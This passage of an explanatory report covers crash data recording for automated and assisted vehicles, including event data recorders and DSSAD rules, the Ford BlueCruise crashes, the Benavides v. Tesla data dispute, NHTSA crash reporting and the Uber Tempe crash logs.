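China's national standard on data recording for automated driving, GB 44497-2024, made recording compulsory when it took effect in January 2026, before the vote on the UN rules. China is also preparing a broader regulation on automated driving. Its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that this regulation would build on the draft global technical regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Chinese records may therefore become more detailed than the UN text requires, but an investigator should check the field list in the recording standard before assuming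 that a record includes an object list or a planned path.

TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* concerns data for monitoring automated vehicles in everyday use in Britain, where most trips end without a crash. Its terms include several measures of how close a vehicle came to crashing. One common measure is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. Another is the deceleration needed to avoid the crash. For a stationary obstacle, this is the square of the speed divided by twice the gap. A car travelling at 31.3 metres per second (70 mph) with a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead has 3.2 seconds to collision and must brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity.

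Calculating either figure requires the distance to another road user and the closing speed. These usually come from the perception software, so a dataset that supports both measures would add some data on perceived objects. It would not need to include a planned path, because both formulas assume that the vehicles keep moving as they are.

### Disputes over what to record

The working group has not settled whether a near miss should trigger a recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission for a trigger based on time to collision, and a position on it from two industry groups, CLEPA for suppliers and OICA for carmakers. By March 2026 the group was discussing near misses as part of a second phase of DSSAD work. It concluded that the concept and its contribution to safety still needed clarifying, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

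Near misses are far more common than crashes, so recording them could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. But a trigger based on time to collision is unreliable if the driving software supplies the distance. If an automated car passes within inches of a cyclist it never detected, the software has no distance to measure and there is no collision, so nothing starts a recording. The recorder would save near misses in which perception worked but miss some in which it failed. It might also save a good deal of data about objects that were never there. A trigger that used an independent sensor could avoid these problems, at extra cost.

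How to record light impacts is also an open question for EDRs. Industry comments on the next revision of UN Regulation 160 discuss how to trigger and lock a recording after a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. A workable trigger would save data from some of the pedestrian crashes that Part 563's threshold misses.

Governments and manufacturers also disagree about how often an EDR should sample data. Regulators argued that they needed 10 samples per second rather than 2 to reconstruct crashes, while industry objected to the burden. The group chose the higher rate in March 2026, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the notes of a June meeting still had the disputed rates in square brackets, which mark unsettled text.

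The length of a recording can matter as much as its sampling rate. Britain's Department for Transport gave the group a paper on an NTSB case in which the car issued a 5-second alert, then an 8-second alert, and then a third telling the driver to put their hands on the wheel. The first two alerts lasted 13 seconds in total. If an automated vehicle went through a similar sequence just before a crash, its event log could show when each alert began, but images from the final 7 seconds would not show the road when the first one sounded. An investigator could establish how long the driver had to respond but not see what had prompted the warning.

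A recording also has to survive the crash. In February the group agreed on wording for power and communication failures, but did not decide whether to require fire-resistant storage. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that allows data to be stored on or off the vehicle. A remote copy would survive a fire that destroyed the car if the car had sent it before losing its connection.

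The group has also put off deciding which EDR requirements should apply to automated vehicles, because it wants to examine their overlap with the DSSAD. In June it passed the question to GRVA and the group responsible for the automated driving rules, and the subject is on the agenda of a meeting in Berlin on 6–8 October 2026. Two recorders would duplicate some data on speed and braking, and their clocks and triggers might not match. But dropping the EDR would remove data that a DSSAD may not replace. An EDR measures how the vehicle's speed changes during the impact, which lasts a fraction of a second, and investigators use this to estimate the crash's severity. A DSSAD that sampled vehicle dynamics ten times a second would take only one or two readings in that time.

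## What the driving computer keeps, and what two Ford crashes showed

Neither Part 563 nor the UN rules approved in 2026 require a Level 2 car to save what its software detected. Some manufacturers save part of it anyway, in the driving computer's own memory. The saved data can include system outputs that an event data recorder lacks, but the manufacturer decides which outputs to keep, for how long and in how much detail. The Philadelphia crash and an earlier one in San Antonio, both fatal crashes in early 2024, show how much those choices matter. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 feature, in hands-free mode. The driving computer kept two seconds of data on the vehicle ahead in the Philadelphia crash and nothing in the San Antonio crash.

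### Why the computer discards most of its data

The Mach-E has a forward camera, five radar units and a camera that faces the driver. According to the NTSB, one frame saved by the driver camera measured 1,280 by 963 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, which is about 3.7 million bytes before compression. Ford saves data on the driver's gaze five times a second. Saving a full uncompressed frame each time would produce 18.5 million bytes a second, or about 67 gigabytes an hour, from this camera alone.

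A driving computer can deal with this by using a rolling buffer, as an EDR does, but the size of the buffer then limits how far back the record goes. In *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions*, Lange, Kelly and colleagues explain that General Motors recorded five seconds of pre-crash data in some 1999 models because that was what fitted in the buffer of an airbag module GM already had. They call this "an opportunistic usage of available capacity".

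Manufacturers also reduce what goes into the file. They can save readings less often than the software produces them. The LAV research system runs 20 cycles a second, so a log with five readings a second would keep one cycle in four. Manufacturers can also save only a few signals and shrink the images. In a crash, Ford's BlueCruise module saves six road images of 120 by 160 pixels each. Together, these have less than a tenth as many pixels as the single frame from the driver camera.

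The Mach-E's BlueCruise module saves data that would help establish a road user's position, speed and heading, but only for the lead vehicle. Lange and colleagues expected the sensors in automated and assisted cars to record such data for every road user in a crash.

### Five records from one car

The Mach-E splits its data between three modules in the car and two programs that send data to Ford over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection.

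| Record | When it saves or sends data | Period | Rate | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | A sharp enough change in acceleration | 5 seconds before the crash | 5 or 10 readings a second | Speed, pedals, steering, status of automatic emergency braking |
| Driver-monitoring module | Airbag module activates, driver brakes suddenly, or automatic braking engages | 5 seconds before to 1 second after | 5 readings a second, plus one image | Where the driver was looking, whether the software rated the driver attentive |
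| BlueCruise module | Airbag module activates or automatic braking engages, among other conditions | 2 seconds before to 3.8 seconds after | 5 readings a second, plus six images one second apart | Lead vehicle, warnings, BlueCruise status |
| Telematic One | Car is on a highway that Ford has approved for hands-free driving | Continuous, with periodic uploads | 1 reading a second | Speed, location, BlueCruise status, alerts |
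| Telematic Two | A driver-monitoring value changes | One entry per change | No fixed rate | Eyes on or off the road, alerts, speed |

When the airbag module activates, it triggers the other two modules. A collision too light to activate it, as many pedestrian collisions are, may leave no record in any of the three unless hard braking triggers one of them. The driver-monitoring module also records only while BlueCruise is engaged, so there might be no gaze data if the driver switched BlueCruise off just before a crash.

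Data that the car uploaded before a crash will survive even if the car is destroyed. But the owner can opt out of sharing it, and the uploads depend on signal strength. Connections can be unreliable. In the Philadelphia crash, the car began an automatic emergency call about two seconds after impact, but needed several attempts and about seven minutes to complete it. The call's recorded message gave the speed as 64 mph, whereas the airbag module had recorded 72.4 mph at impact. The NTSB thinks the lower speed may have been measured shortly after impact.

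### San Antonio

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

Ford retrieved and decrypted the BlueCruise module's data for the NTSB, but the module held nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have kept the module from saving data. Police photographs and body-camera video show the hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. But an impact can cut power to one module while lights on another circuit keep working, so Ford's explanation remains possible. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. Part 563 sets crash-survival requirements for EDR data, but no US rule does so for a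 driving computer's data.

Telematic One did not fill the gap, because its data covered only about ten minutes of the trip and ended roughly 5 minutes and 30 seconds before impact. At the speed of the crash, the car would have travelled nearly seven miles in that time. The last batch of data may have been waiting to upload when the car crashed, but the NTSB gives no reason for the cut-off and notes that Ford had not designed the program to capture crashes. Even a complete record would have had only one reading for every 110 feet travelled at that speed.

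The other three records did work, and they show a steady speed, no braking and no evasive steering. They also show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. The NTSB points out that these two separate data elements together help investigators tell whether a driver disabled the system or the system did not respond to a hazard.

The surviving data do not fully support the NTSB's statement that the car made no request because it did not detect a hazard. In Philadelphia, the same model with the same software reported a stationary vehicle just before impact but still made no request for emergency braking. The San Antonio car might also have detected the Honda without enough confidence to brake, or its cruise control might have detected the Honda and ignored it, as Ford designed it to do above 65 mph. The BlueCruise module would normally have saved the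 readings and confidence levels needed to choose between these explanations.

None of the Ford's systems recorded the Chevrolet that had changed lanes to avoid the Honda moments before the crash, so the data could not show whether the Chevrolet had been directly in front of the Ford and blocked its view of the Honda. The Chevrolet's driver said she saw the crash in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds after changing lanes. From her account, the Ford driver's account and the clear view along the road, the NTSB concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her and that the Honda had not suddenly come into view.

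Even a working module would have covered only the last two of the roughly 12 seconds the Honda was in view. It would have shown what the software reported about the Honda over the last 220 feet or so, but not whether the software had detected the Honda earlier and then lost it.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at about 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

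This time the BlueCruise module saved a record, although the last 2.8 seconds of its data after impact were invalid. The table combines the main readings before impact with images from the forward camera. The fused output is what the software reported after combining camera and radar data.

| Time before impact | Ford's speed | Fused camera and radar output | Confidence (0 to 5) | Saved image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
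| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | 0 | Lights or reflectors in the distance |
| 1.8 s | 71.0 mph | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | No vehicle, in six consecutive readings | 0 | At 1.0 s, a vehicle about 100 feet (30 m) ahead and the apparent shape of a person beside it |
| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | 0 | None |
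| 0.2 s | 72.0 mph | Stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | 0 | None |
| 0 s | 72.3 mph | Stationary vehicle at 0 m, 0.95 m to the left | 0 | The same vehicle, just before impact |

Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5.

The moving vehicle in the first two rows was probably a Hyundai Genesis, not one of the stopped cars. From the Ford's speed, the NTSB calculated that the Elantra was 209 feet ahead at 2.0 seconds. The reported vehicle was 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right, which put it in the centre lane just beyond the Elantra. Tyre marks and a police report showed that the Genesis had swerved round the stopped cars shortly before, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford had tracked it.

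The module also saved a calculated time to collision of 7.3 seconds for this vehicle. Dividing 71 metres by 7.3 seconds gives a closing speed of about 22 mph, so the Genesis was doing about 49 mph. At that closing speed, the gap should have shrunk by about two metres before the next reading, yet both readings are 71 metres. The distance may have been rounded, or the software may have been losing track of the car. Either way, an investigator should not treat the figure as accurate to the metre.

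### How far to trust a recorded output

A recorded output is calculated and can be wrong. The saved image at 1.0 second shows a vehicle in the left lane, while the fused output at the same moment is "no vehicle". The Elantra's own event data recorder shows the car at 0 mph with its engine idling for the five seconds before impact, so the Ford's "stationary" readings were correct and its six "no vehicle" readings were wrong. The Elantra was in the Ford's lane the whole time the Ford closed from about 165 feet to about 65 feet away.

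The Prius also had a recorder, but it could record a rear impact only with the ignition on. It held no data from this crash, so there was no second recording to compare.

The file also contains default values that look like detections. During the six "no vehicle" readings, the field for the type of vehicle still contains "moving". According to the NTSB, the software enters this by default when it has detected nothing within 150 metres. An investigator who read only that field might conclude that the Ford had been following a moving car until half a second before the crash.

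The confidence figure is also easy to misread. It is 0 for every reading in the table, including those for the Genesis, which was certainly there, so a 0 beside the Elantra does not by itself show that the software had hardly registered it. The NTSB calls the figure a detection confidence level in one place, and elsewhere attributes the lack of braking to low confidence that the stationary vehicle was a threat. A car can detect another vehicle with certainty and still not classify it as a threat, so investigators need the manufacturer's definition of the field before drawing conclusions from it.

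Even with these cautions, the record shows that the fused output did not report the Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact and that the car never requested emergency braking. That detection came too late to help much, whatever its confidence. In a braking example, the NTSB assumes that a car takes 0.2 seconds to reach full braking and then slows at 1 g, about the hardest stop such a car can manage on a dry road. On those assumptions, braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have slowed the Ford only from about 72 mph to 66 mph. To stop in time, the Ford would have had to start braking about 190 feet away, or 1.8 seconds before impact. At that moment the fused output included the Genesis but not the Elantra.

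### What the Philadelphia record leaves open

The record does not show why the software missed the Elantra. The forward camera's output, which the module saved separately, never showed a threat, and the fields for a blocked or faulty camera were normal. The NTSB therefore thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar. Several explanations remain, all of which would have produced the same six readings. The camera's detector may have scored an unfamiliar shape in the dark as background. The radar may have picked up the Elantra earlier, and the software may have discarded the signal because bridges and signs produce similar ones. The step that combines data from the two sensors may have required them to agree.

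The saved images are too coarse to help much. If an image is 160 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide would fill about eight pixels at 100 feet. The NTSB could not confirm from the images whether the Elantra's rear lights were on or were reflecting the Ford's headlights. The detector probably worked from a much larger image, so an object hard to make out in the saved copy may have been clearer in the original.

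The two-second record also does not show when the Genesis changed lanes, so it is unknown whether the Genesis had been hiding the Elantra from the Ford. Without traffic in the way, the curve and slope of the road allowed a view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at 71 mph. If the Genesis had only just moved aside, the Ford's software and driver had much less time than that. A five-second record, the length the airbag module already saved for speed and braking, would have covered the full distance visible without traffic.

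If the recorded distances are roughly right, the Genesis was already beyond the Elantra at 2.0 seconds, so it could not have blocked the view during the six "no vehicle" readings. But it could have blocked the view earlier and left the software little time to track the Elantra before those readings. Missing a car that had been in view for five seconds would suggest a more serious weakness in the software's perception than missing one that had just appeared.

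No record shows whether the collision warning reached the driver. This matters less in this crash because the request for the warning came too late for anyone to react. If the request had come three seconds earlier, investigators could not have told whether the driver ignored the warning or never received it.

The Mach-E has an optional form of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, which it takes from a map or from signs its camera reads. Drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The car's records also omit whether this feature was on and what limit the software had detected. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because the car was doing 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, where the feature would have allowed no more than 65 mph.

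That inference assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The NTSB considers that it should have, since the signs were clearly visible and the camera's reading takes priority over the map. But the map still had the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed the feature to run at up to 75 mph. If the camera had missed the signs, the feature could have been on at the speed the car was travelling. The NTSB's conclusion is probably right, but no record shows that the camera read the signs.

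### Two drivers rated attentive

In both crashes, the driver-monitoring module worked and rated the driver attentive for the last five seconds, but the NTSB found that both drivers had been distracted.

In the San Antonio crash, the software rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence, which the gaze data contradict. In the final five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. These glances add up to one second on the road, although another passage of the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station.

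The software defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back restarted the count. None of the driver's glances at the screen came close to five seconds. The rating was correct under that definition, but it is poor evidence of whether he was watching the road.

On its own, the module's one image of him, from two seconds before impact, could also misleadingly suggest that he was falling asleep, because his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. According to the gaze data, the image was taken during the 1.6-second look at the screen. His head was turned slightly to the right, which fits with someone looking down at the middle of the dashboard.

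The Telematic Two data cover a longer period and show that the car alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact for looking away from the road. Such an alert comes after either five or eight seconds, depending on where the driver is looking, but the program does not record which. The NTSB therefore added either 10 or 16 seconds for the two alerts to the four seconds in the module's data, and could say only that he had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

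In the Philadelphia crash, the software placed the driver's gaze on the windshield for all five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. Most of the object is outside the frame, but its straight lower edge is visible, and her thumb is wrapped around the side facing her.

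In November 2024, investigators tested whether the software could have misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road. They put a volunteer in a stationary Mach-E, matched his position to the image, and had him look at various points while they read the software's output. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software recorded him as looking at the instruments. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software recorded him as looking at the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The volunteer was three inches taller than the driver, and his position may not have matched hers exactly.

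The test shows that the driver could have been looking at a phone while the software rated her attentive, but it does not prove that she was. The NTSB never obtained her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show the use of other apps. The NTSB based its finding that phone use was likely on the image, the test and her failure to react to the stopped cars.

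The gaze reading may have been accurate. If she was looking at a phone held between her face and the windshield, her eyes did point towards the windshield. The error would then be in the rule that counted any gaze in that direction as attention to the road.

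## Who can obtain and read the data

A data file can survive a crash intact but be accessible only to the company that designed it. After the Philadelphia crash, state police investigators read the event data recorders of the two stopped cars, a Hyundai and a Toyota. According to the NTSB, the investigators could not get information about BlueCruise from the Ford that had hit the two cars, so the NTSB asked Ford for it.

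### Why police can read one file and not another

Part 563 requires a carmaker that installs an EDR to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Police or a hired expert can connect the tool to the airbag module and get a report that shows the speed in ordinary units and the brake as "on" or "off". In a lawsuit, each side can read the module and check the other's result.

No US rule of this kind covers the driving computer, and investigators often face more than one obstacle to reading its data. The file may be encrypted, as it was in the San Antonio Ford. Carmakers have a legitimate reason to encrypt these files, which can hold records of a driver's movements and pictures of the driver's face. But encryption also makes investigators depend on the company whose product they are investigating.

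An outsider may be unable to make much sense of a file even after it is decrypted. It can contain thousands of values under internal names, with codes and defaults that only the software's developers know. For example, Ford's module stores "moving" when it has detected nothing. Usually, only the manufacturer has the software to convert the values into a form people can follow, such as a video with boxes drawn around detected objects. The best copy of the data may also be on the company's servers, where an outsider cannot search for it.

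Nearly all of these obstacles arose in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal lawsuit in Miami over a fatal 2019 crash. The plaintiffs obtained the main file five and a half years after the crash.

### The Key Largo crash

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what could go to trial, sets out what happened on the road, most of which the parties agreed on. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with little lighting that ends in a T-junction. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee raised the speed to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator.

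McGee then dropped his phone, as he later told the emergency operator, and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

### How the file went missing

After a crash, a Tesla of this kind gathers its data into a package that the company calls a snapshot. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the car then compresses the snapshot and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's system indexes it under the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer, unpacks it, and spreads the files across its servers under a second number for the trip. Tesla can use the files to make an "augmented video",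 which shows what the car's software was detecting and commanding.

The car sent its snapshot to Tesla almost immediately. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post account based on court records and interviews, Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking the file for deletion. Trial testimony described this as standard practice. It presumably frees storage, but it leaves Tesla with the only copy that is safe from being overwritten.

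About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Powering on such a computer can start automatic processes, including software updates, that may overwrite a file marked for deletion.

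Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched for the snapshot under the computer's number and the trip number, didn't find it, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

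The forward camera's footage could not replace the snapshot, because it did not show what the software had detected. Tesla said it could not produce an augmented video without the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla recovered more log data but not the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot from a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. One of them, a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, told the Post that he found the key data within minutes. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers throughout.

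### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat it as established that the car was defective. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Its lawyer later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy".

In April 2025 Judge Bloom refused both requests. She found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the file deliberately, and noted that the plaintiffs had it three months before the trial. But the sanctions order called Tesla's failure to find the file negligent and required Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable costs for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

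At the trial that July, a crash reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted the car's data, according to *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025). Thadani and Siddiqui report that a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy as well. This testimony is hard to reconcile with a simple failed search. Tesla maintains that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had been neither deleted nor corrupted.

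These accounts could all be partly true. If someone removed the package or its index entries after the system unpacked the files, a search by number would have found nothing even though the files survived. The sanctions order does not adopt this or any other explanation for the failed search.

The case shows that when a manufacturer says it has no data, this may mean only that one search of one index failed. The car's memory could prove that Tesla had received the file, but only because the police had kept the computers for five years. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

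### What the recovered file showed

While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car's software detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The car gave no audible warning and never engaged automatic emergency braking.

The table lists the main distances in order, assuming a constant 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second. The braking figure is the NTSB's estimate for a car braking as hard as it can from that speed on a dry road.

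| Point in the approach | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| The augmented video shows a detected vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot switched itself off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Last chance to stop by braking | 146 feet | 1.6 seconds |
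| The augmented video shows a detected pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

The first distance is to the junction, not the Tahoe, so the driver had slightly more than 11 seconds. The radar figure comes from the plaintiffs' reading of log data that Tesla produced late. The order mentions the figure but does not rule on whether it is correct.

On these figures, a car that began braking at 170 feet would have had just enough room to stop. Its software would have had about a quarter of a second to confirm the detection and request braking. Full braking from 116 feet would have cut the speed at impact to about 30 mph. If the plaintiffs are right about the radar, the software had another two seconds to rule out a false detection.

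The car also recorded that Autopilot "aborted" 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, but it did not record why. The software may have reacted to the end of the road or to something unrelated, and an investigator cannot tell which from this record.

### Why the car did not brake

Tesla did not dispute the detections. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) gave several reasons why they did not lead to braking, and each reason implies something different about the software.

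One reason, according to Tesla, was that its emergency braking and collision warning were designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, like every other such system in 2019. The Tahoe was off the road and side-on. Tesla's explanation was that the software had correctly classified it as outside the lane and ignored it to avoid braking for false threats.

Tesla also said the detections came from a "shadow mode", software that runs alongside the working system to gather data for future features and cannot steer or brake. If so, a box around the Tahoe in the video does not show that the software controlling the brakes also detected it.

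Autopilot's cruise control does not brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and the car had displayed a message to that effect about 66 seconds before the crash. McGee never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way. Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged at that level, but they disputed whether his acceleration had disabled automatic emergency braking, which can operate at speeds up to 90 mph.

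The plaintiffs did not have a complete answer either. Their crash reconstruction expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged before the trial that he had never conclusively said that emergency braking should have activated. Their case rested partly on other design choices, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for, according to the owner's manual.

Thadani and Siddiqui report that the video also shows the car planning a path through the Tahoe. This fits Tesla's account if the planned path came from the working software and the detection came from shadow mode. If both came from the same software, it had detected an obstacle and planned to drive through it anyway. A viewer cannot tell which is true from the lines and boxes drawn on the same picture.

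The file therefore showed what some part of the software had detected but not why the car failed to brake. To explain that, an investigator would also need to know which program produced each detection, whether the emergency braking function received it, whether that function was active, and which rule it applied. Much of this is in the source code and design documents, which no crash recorder stores.

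### The verdict and Tesla's challenge

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Insurance Journal reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued mainly that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had driven the road dozens of times, knew he had to brake for the stop sign, and admitted he would not have crashed if he had been watching. He was speeding, with a foot on the accelerator and at least one hand on the wheel. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision at that speed.

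The evidence on McGee's conduct is strong, but some of it is also relevant to Autopilot's design. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car, and he often regained access by stopping, shifting into park and driving off again. It had locked him out once earlier on the day of the crash. Tesla had records of this behaviour, according to the summary-judgment order, but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

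Tesla's other main complaint was that the missing file had dominated the trial. Three witnesses testified only about the file, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla argued that this was irrelevant and prejudicial, since the court had already found no bad faith. It said Judge Bloom ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard it, and then refused to give a corrective instruction.

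Tesla has a point about the design claims, because what a company does with a file after a crash cannot change whether the car was defective when it crashed. It is less clear whether the evidence changed the verdict. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, but she was not a juror. Tesla's lawyer had told jurors that the file helped Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

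Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. An appeal followed (No. 26-10858).

### How the regulator learns of crashes

Lawsuits of this kind reach a few crashes, years after they happen. NHTSA has a faster but much shallower source of information, its Standing General Order on crash reporting, which dates from 2021. Under the order, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 assistance, and a separate set of requirements covers Levels 3 to 5. According to the NTSB, a Level 2 crash is reportable if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and at least one of these applies:

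- someone died;
- someone went to hospital;
- the crash involved a vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days. The period begins when the company learns of the crash, so a manufacturer doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about.

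Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked for details. Both cars had been sending data to Ford, but that data did not include airbag activation. The Philadelphia car's automatic emergency call reported the crash, but Ford had not designed the call to transmit whether BlueCruise was on.

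The reporting totals suggest that Ford's difficulty is common. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. The next-highest carmaker reported 99, Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each.

These numbers do not show that Teslas crash more often. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent, while the NTSB's figures imply a share of about a quarter for all other companies combined. An industry study with NHTSA found that more than half of new 2023 cars from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, could provide Level 2 assistance. Differences in how the systems work and how much people use them may explain part of the gap in reported crashes, but underreporting of other manufacturers' crashes, which the NTSB considers likely, is the more convincing explanation given how Ford found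 out about its own.

To report a crash, a company must know both that it happened and whether the system was in use, but a Level 2 car need not record or transmit whether the system was on. Companies that monitor their cars closely therefore appear to account for most of the crashes in the database, because those that collect little data may have few to report. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes.

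### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes most of the information in these reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some entries as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Companies argue that competitors could use these details to work out how well each software version performs.

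The commercial concern is plausible for software version numbers, since a competitor could count the crashes for each version. But without the version number, an outside researcher cannot tell whether a fault persisted after an update. The commercial case for withholding the written account is weaker when the account covers only what the car did and what it hit. Even unredacted entries can lack detail. For 11 of Ford's 35 reports, the NTSB could not tell from the database how the company had learned of the crash.

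Confidentiality also limits what the public learns from lawsuits. The plaintiffs in the Miami case told the Post that they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla. Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial. If the plaintiffs had accepted, the augmented video might never have been shown in open court.

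## What full logs of a modular system can show

In the Ford and Tesla crashes, investigators had only fragments of what the software had computed. Companies that test automated vehicles have reason to keep much fuller logs, because their engineers need the messages between modules to find faults. After crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, investigators used such logs to trace each car's actions to particular rules in its software.

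### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman while the automated driving system was in control. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but phone records show she was streaming a television show, and a camera recorded her looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact.

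According to the NTSB's final report, the Volvo's factory-fitted modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber gave investigators data from its own equipment for the car's entire 39 minutes on public roads, including how the software had labelled the woman, the path it predicted for her, and the actions it planned for the car.

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Plan or action |
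|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No response to her |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | No response to her |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | No response to her |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No response to her |
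| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | No response to her |
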